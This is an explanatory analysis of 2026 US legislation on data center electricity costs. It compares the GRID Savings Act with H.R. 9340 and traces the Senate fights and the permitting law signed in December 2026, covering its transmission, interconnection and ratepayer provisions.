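The House's Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, was sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Castor argued that ratepayers should not have to subsidize wealthy corporations' growing energy demands (Office of Senator Husted, 2026). Heinrich makes much the same argument, but the two bills would act on it very differently.

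| | GRID Savings Act | H.R. 9340 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest user covered | 150 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Costs addressed | Transmission | Generation, transmission and distribution |
| Who would act | FERC | State utility regulators |
| Timetable | Final rule within one year | Start considering a standard within one year, finish within two |
| Obligation | Binding federal rule | States may reject the standard |

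H.R. 9340 calls for data centers to cover a wider range of costs than Heinrich's bill does. Heinrich's bill does not make large users pay for new power plants, which can cost far more than the lines that connect a data center. But a state could comply with H.R. 9340 by holding a proceeding and then deciding to change nothing.

Latitude Media counted 18 states that already have a special data center tariff in effect or approved, half with Democratic governors and half with Republican ones. The median tariff starts at 50 megawatts, a third of Heinrich's threshold. H.R. 9340 would mainly push the remaining states to consider similar tariffs. That would have some value, because consumer groups could make their case in a formal proceeding, but it would not guarantee anyone a lower bill.

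### The objection on the Senate floor

The House passed H.R. 9340 by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. The next day, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican with a similar bill, asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote. A single senator can stop this procedure, and Heinrich did so by objecting.

"It's not enough for us to tell states to consider making data centers pay," Heinrich said, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He wanted legislation "with real teeth" and asked the Senate to pass the GRID Savings Act instead. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected and called Heinrich's actions "Democrat obstruction".

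Husted argued for the bill partly as a way to keep public support for data centers. He said that companies should pay for the expansion they need, and warned that if people expected every new data center to raise their bills, communities would reject projects and China would gain ground. Heinrich also opposes moratoriums on new data centers. On the Senate floor, he called for Congress to make developers engage with communities, conserve water, and use clean energy and battery storage, none of which the GRID Savings Act requires.

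The election made compromise harder. Husted was in a close race against Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator whose campaign ads called Husted the "face of data centers". Democrats knew that passing the bill could help him, according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026). Heinrich had told Siegel (2026), in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, that his bill would be a top priority if Democrats won the Senate and he became chairman.

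Majority Leader John Thune brought H.R. 9340 back on September 30. It needed 60 votes to proceed and got 57, including four from Democrats: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Thune said Democrats had no reason to block it except to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said the law should require data centers to cover their costs, as Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported.

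Heinrich was right that H.R. 9340 would not have required any data center to pay anything. Husted's reply, that no stronger bill could pass before the election, was fair. The two bills were also compatible, since states could have considered their own standards while FERC wrote a rule for transmission. The best argument for blocking the weaker bill was that once Congress had passed a bill called the Ratepayer Protection Act, its members would have had less reason to vote for a binding requirement.

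Moreno's objection stopped the GRID Savings Act that day, and it did not become law as a separate bill. But the permitting law Trump signed on December 3 directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity and grid-upgrade costs, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

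## Power supply, permitting and the law of December 2026

Heinrich also wants to increase the supply of electricity, which charging data centers for their grid connections does not do. At hearings in July 2025 and March 2026, he argued for connecting new power plants faster, building more transmission, using clean power before gas, and ending the Trump administration's blocks on wind and solar projects.

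### The case for clean supply first

Heinrich objects to relying on gas partly because of price. The most expensive plant running at a given hour usually sets the wholesale price of electricity, and that plant often burns gas. Gas also heats nearly half of American homes. A data center that burns a lot of gas competes with households for fuel, even if it has its own power plant and isn't connected to the grid.

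He also has an argument based on speed. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that more than 2 terawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025. That is more than the capacity of all the power plants now running in the country, and 85 percent of it was renewables and storage. Developers will never build some of these projects, but even a fraction of them would add a lot of capacity.

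Meanwhile the administration was stopping projects that already had permits. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later. Developers who have seen this happen will charge more for the risk or build something else.

The administration and many Republicans reply that wind and solar depend on the weather, while a data center runs day and night. They would rather add gas and nuclear plants and keep old coal plants open. Their objection is serious for a grid that relies on wind and solar alone, because today's batteries typically cover a few hours, not a windless week. But it is a much weaker reason to halt a nearly finished wind farm, since gas plants can burn less fuel whenever the wind farm runs.

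### Moratoriums, water and local benefit

Heinrich's opposition to data center moratoriums fits the same argument. If new plants and lines can meet the demand, and developers pay for what they need, there is less reason to stop building data centers. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, takes the opposite view.

The best argument for a pause is timing. A utility that signs a contract with a data center today may commit its other customers to decades of costs, and a rule that takes effect two years later may not apply to that contract. But a local moratorium can move the project to the next county on the same grid, where it affects power prices just as much. A national moratorium would avoid that problem but would also stop the projects that lower other customers' bills.

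Voters' views are closer to Pallone's. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier.

Other senators have proposed measures short of a moratorium. ACEG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for transmission, lists a bill from Josh Hawley that would require new data centers to use off-grid power and give existing ones ten years to switch. That would keep grid costs off household bills, but it could also push developers toward gas plants on their own sites, which Heinrich wants to avoid. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would instead encourage separate connection queues and electricity rates for data centers.

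Heinrich supports construction on the conditions he set out on the Senate floor, which include water conservation and community consultation. Water is especially important in a dry state like New Mexico, and saving it often takes more electricity, because evaporative cooling uses less power than most alternatives but consumes water. Heinrich also tried to encourage local benefits in his earlier FASTER Act, on permits for power lines, which combined time limits on FERC's decisions with incentives for developers to sign community benefit agreements. These contracts promise a locality money, jobs or services.

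### Connecting plants before the grid has room

Heinrich introduced the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act in July 2026. Its central idea is to let power plants connect quickly if they agree to cut output when the grid is full.

A new plant normally has to wait for a connection study. If the network can't carry its power under difficult conditions, the plant may then have to wait years for an upgrade, even if the line would be full on only a few days a year.

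A hypothetical 200-megawatt solar farm applies to connect to a line that has room for only 120 megawatts on the sunniest spring afternoons. Under Heinrich's approach, it connects now and cuts its output to 120 megawatts during those hours. If the line is that full for 300 hours a year, the farm loses at most 24,000 megawatt-hours. A farm of this size might produce about 440,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it loses at most about 5.5 percent of its output and starts selling the rest years earlier.

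Texas already connects plants in roughly this way and has added wind, solar and batteries very quickly. The main weakness of the approach is that plants can be built faster than lines, which has forced Texas to cut back a lot of wind and solar output in the west of the state. The 300 hours could become 1,000 if other solar farms join the same line, so a bank lending to the first one needs to know who will bear that risk. A plant that can't deliver its power when the grid is full may also be of little help during a shortage. Faster connection makes better use of existing lines, but new lines are still needed.

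The GRID Savings Act offers data centers a similar bargain.

Heinrich also supports using AI in connection studies, in which engineers simulate the network with each new plant under many combinations of demand and equipment failure. When one developer drops out of the queue, they may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Software that automates this work could save months, but it can't shorten the wait for a transformer. An engineer still has to check the results, because an overload that a study misses could cause a blackout.

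### The bargain with Lee, Capito and Whitehouse

Heinrich got much of his power supply agenda into law through a far larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026. He wrote it with Mike Lee, the Energy Committee's chairman, and with the leaders of the Environment and Public Works Committee, Republican Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island.

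Congress had tried to change permitting law before. Joe Manchin's 2022 permitting bill failed as an amendment to the defense bill. His 2024 version, written with the Republican John Barrasso, passed the Energy Committee by 15 votes to 4 but never reached the Senate floor.

The new talks nearly failed too. Heinrich and Whitehouse suspended them in December 2025, when the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects. The two Democrats had little reason to speed up permitting if the administration could cancel the permits it disliked. Protection for existing permits therefore became an essential part of the deal.

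The four senators released their 417-page text on September 30, 2026. They later offered a revised version as a substitute for the entire text of H.R. 2347, a House tax bill on an unrelated subject. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) has two halves, according to its table of contents. The first comes from the environment committee and covers environmental reviews, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, lawsuits, permit protection and nuclear licensing. The second comes from the energy committee and begins with electric transmission.

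### What changes for transmission

High-voltage lines between states take about ten years to build, and some are never built. King and colleagues examined the most detailed kind of federal environmental review since 2010 and found that it took a median of 34 months for transmission projects (53 reviews) and 15 months for pipelines (35 reviews). The length and routes of the lines may explain some of the gap, but pipelines also have a legal advantage. FERC can approve an interstate gas pipeline itself, whereas a power line usually needs permission from every state it crosses.

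FERC has had a "backstop" power to approve some transmission lines since 2005, but only inside corridors that DOE had first designated as nationally important. It approved no lines this way over the next two decades. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* that the September bill removed the corridor requirement and let FERC issue a permit when a line is in the public interest. The bill also let FERC process an application at the same time as the states, so a developer would not have to wait for a state to refuse before applying to FERC.

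This takes real power away from the states. A state that gets little electricity from a line may have good reasons to object to towers across its land. But if each state has a veto, one state can block a line that would benefit several others.

A transmission line needs an agreement on who will pay for it as well as a permit. The bill requires planners in neighboring regions to plan lines together and gives them a federal framework for dividing the cost. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in DiGangi (2026), *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*. Some Republicans wanted to restrict cost sharing instead. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota has a bill that would prohibit charging a state's consumers for certain lines unless the state's officials expressly consented. This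 would protect people from paying for a line they don't need, but it would also let a state benefit from a line while refusing to contribute to its cost.

The bill also ends the federal right of first refusal, under which the existing utility gets the first chance to build a line in its area. Outside developers could then compete for the work, which may reduce the price. Utilities have argued that competitive bidding adds delay.

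Heinrich's fact sheet, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper*, lists several measures that could add supply sooner than a new line:

- Grid operators must use automated systems to speed up connections for new energy projects.
- They must also use grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors that show when cool or windy weather allows a line to carry more power.
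- Wholesale markets must admit small generators and "virtual power plants", which are groups of home batteries and other devices that an operator controls together.
- The Bureau of Land Management must decide on geothermal drilling permits within 60 days, and exploration that barely disturbs the land needs no further environmental review.

The requirement for automated connection systems is close to what Heinrich wanted from AI, although conventional software could also meet it.

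Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, judged these provisions more ambitious than Manchin's 2024 bill, mainly because they give FERC firmer legal grounds for aggressive action. They also give FERC much more work, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, wrote that the main question is what the commission will do first. A rule on regional planning may take years to produce a transmission line, whereas faster connection studies could help power plants already waiting to connect.

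### The data center clause and the GRID Savings Act

The law's "ratepayer protection" section addresses the same problem as the GRID Savings Act. Congress has now told FERC to write the general rule on large loads that the agency declined to write in June.

Accounts of the September text suggest that this clause is stricter than Heinrich's own bill:

| | GRID Savings Act | Affordability and Jobs Act, September version |
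|---|---|---|
| Method | FERC rule within a year | Mandatory rulemaking on large loads, according to Lala |
| The customer's own connection | Customer pays in full | Data center pays, according to Heinrich |
| Upgrades to the shared network | Customer pays first and gets the money back as credits | Data center pays all associated transmission costs, according to Heinrich |
| Other customers | Protected if the project fails, but help pay for credited upgrades | Not charged for data center costs, according to King and colleagues |

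The most important difference is how shared upgrades are treated. A strict ban on charging other customers would seem to rule out the credits that the GRID Savings Act gives data centers.

But much depends on how FERC defines a data center's costs. Lala describes the rule as covering the "incremental costs" of large loads, meaning the costs that would not exist without them. Suppose a utility planned to replace a transformer in 2030 and a data center forces it to do so in 2027. The incremental cost could be the full cost of the transformer or only the added expense of buying it three years early. Consumer advocates will argue for the first reading and developers for the second.

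It is also unclear whether the clause covers more than transmission costs, the only costs Heinrich's fact sheet mentions. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) described the final bill as designed to make developers pay for their own power, which would be a much larger obligation. If the clause covers only transmission, households could still see higher bills.

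### The votes and the Democratic split

The bill cleared its first procedural vote in the Senate on November 9, 2026, according to the National Association of Counties. The Senate passed it on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3.

Most House Democrats voted against the bill, but 46 voted for it. Clean energy supporters were also divided. The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and storage companies, praised the bill, while most environmental groups opposed it. St. John (2026) reported in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even groups fighting the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to US climate goals.

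They objected to the other part of the compromise, which shortens environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes federal permits harder to cancel. These changes apply to gas pipelines and data centers as well as wind farms. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, said the law gave Trump two more years of "greater power with fewer guardrails and less accountability".

The protection for permits shows why this was a hard choice. Heinrich and Whitehouse wanted it because the administration had been stopping wind farms. House Speaker Mike Johnson welcomed it too, saying in his office's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) that permits could no longer "be canceled for political reasons". But the protection also stops the next president from canceling projects that Trump approves.

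Weiss (2026), in *The Senate permitting bill would lock in data centers and nuclear waste*, gives the example of Project Beehive in Utah, where a startup called Valar Atomics wants to put 456 small nuclear reactors on more than 9,000 acres of public land to power a data center complex. Weiss argues that the bill would make such a project nearly impossible to undo once the administration had approved it. A permit would not guarantee that the project goes ahead, because the company still has to license, finance and build the reactors. The concern about public land is still reasonable, particularly for people nearby who may have less time and fewer legal routes to object.

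Opponents also called the bill a gift to the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*, reported that they feared it would help developers build gas-powered data centers. Some supporters said it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap rejected both claims. Power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centers, so a law that speeds up plants, pipelines and power lines helps their developers even if it also makes them pay more.

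Heinrich replied that the country needs more electricity, "cheaper and faster". He said the bill would protect important environmental reviews and replace voluntary promises from data center companies with a requirement to pay. The law also sets up a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers. This advice could help a small county negotiate over water or taxes, but developers don't have to agree to the county's terms.

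The best numerical evidence for his side comes from King and colleagues, who modeled the main energy provisions of the September version. They projected these effects in 2040, compared with no new law:

| Effect | Projected change |
|---|---|
| Average household electricity bill | $50 to $78 a year lower |
| Additional clean power capacity built by 2040 | 17 to 249 gigawatts |
| Liquefied natural gas exports | 8 to 15 percent higher |
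| Greenhouse gas emissions | 5 to 148 million metric tons a year lower |

The household saving is welcome but small, at about $4 to $6.50 a month. The range for clean power is so wide that the model is a much better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Emissions fall in every case, which is good evidence against the claim that the pipeline provisions would cancel out the climate benefits. But the model covers only part of the law, and it can't show whether weaker reviews would damage a particular river or habitat.

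The rise in gas exports is awkward for Heinrich because he argues that heavy gas use by data centers raises prices for everyone else, and selling more gas abroad can do the same. The projected fall in electricity bills suggests that the other provisions outweigh this effect for power customers, but it does not show how people who heat their homes with gas would be affected.

### The expected chairmanship

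Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, which puts Heinrich in line to chair the Energy Committee. Senate Democrats and then the full Senate must first approve committee posts after the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Two other committee Democrats, Ron Wyden and Maria Cantwell, have served longer in the Senate, but each already leads the Democrats on another major committee.

The election also helps explain why the four senators hurried. Blum reported that any version of the permitting bill looked less likely to pass in 2027 under Democratic control. Heinrich might have had more power as chairman, but he would have faced more pressure from his own party to reject the concessions that made the deal possible.

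Before the election, Heinrich said the GRID Savings Act would be a top priority if he became chairman. The new law gives him less reason to pass that bill unchanged, especially since the bill's credits could be more generous to data centers than the rule FERC must now write. He could instead use the chairmanship to press FERC for a strict definition of data center costs and to hold hearings on his conditions for water, clean energy and community consultation. Any new requirement would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature.
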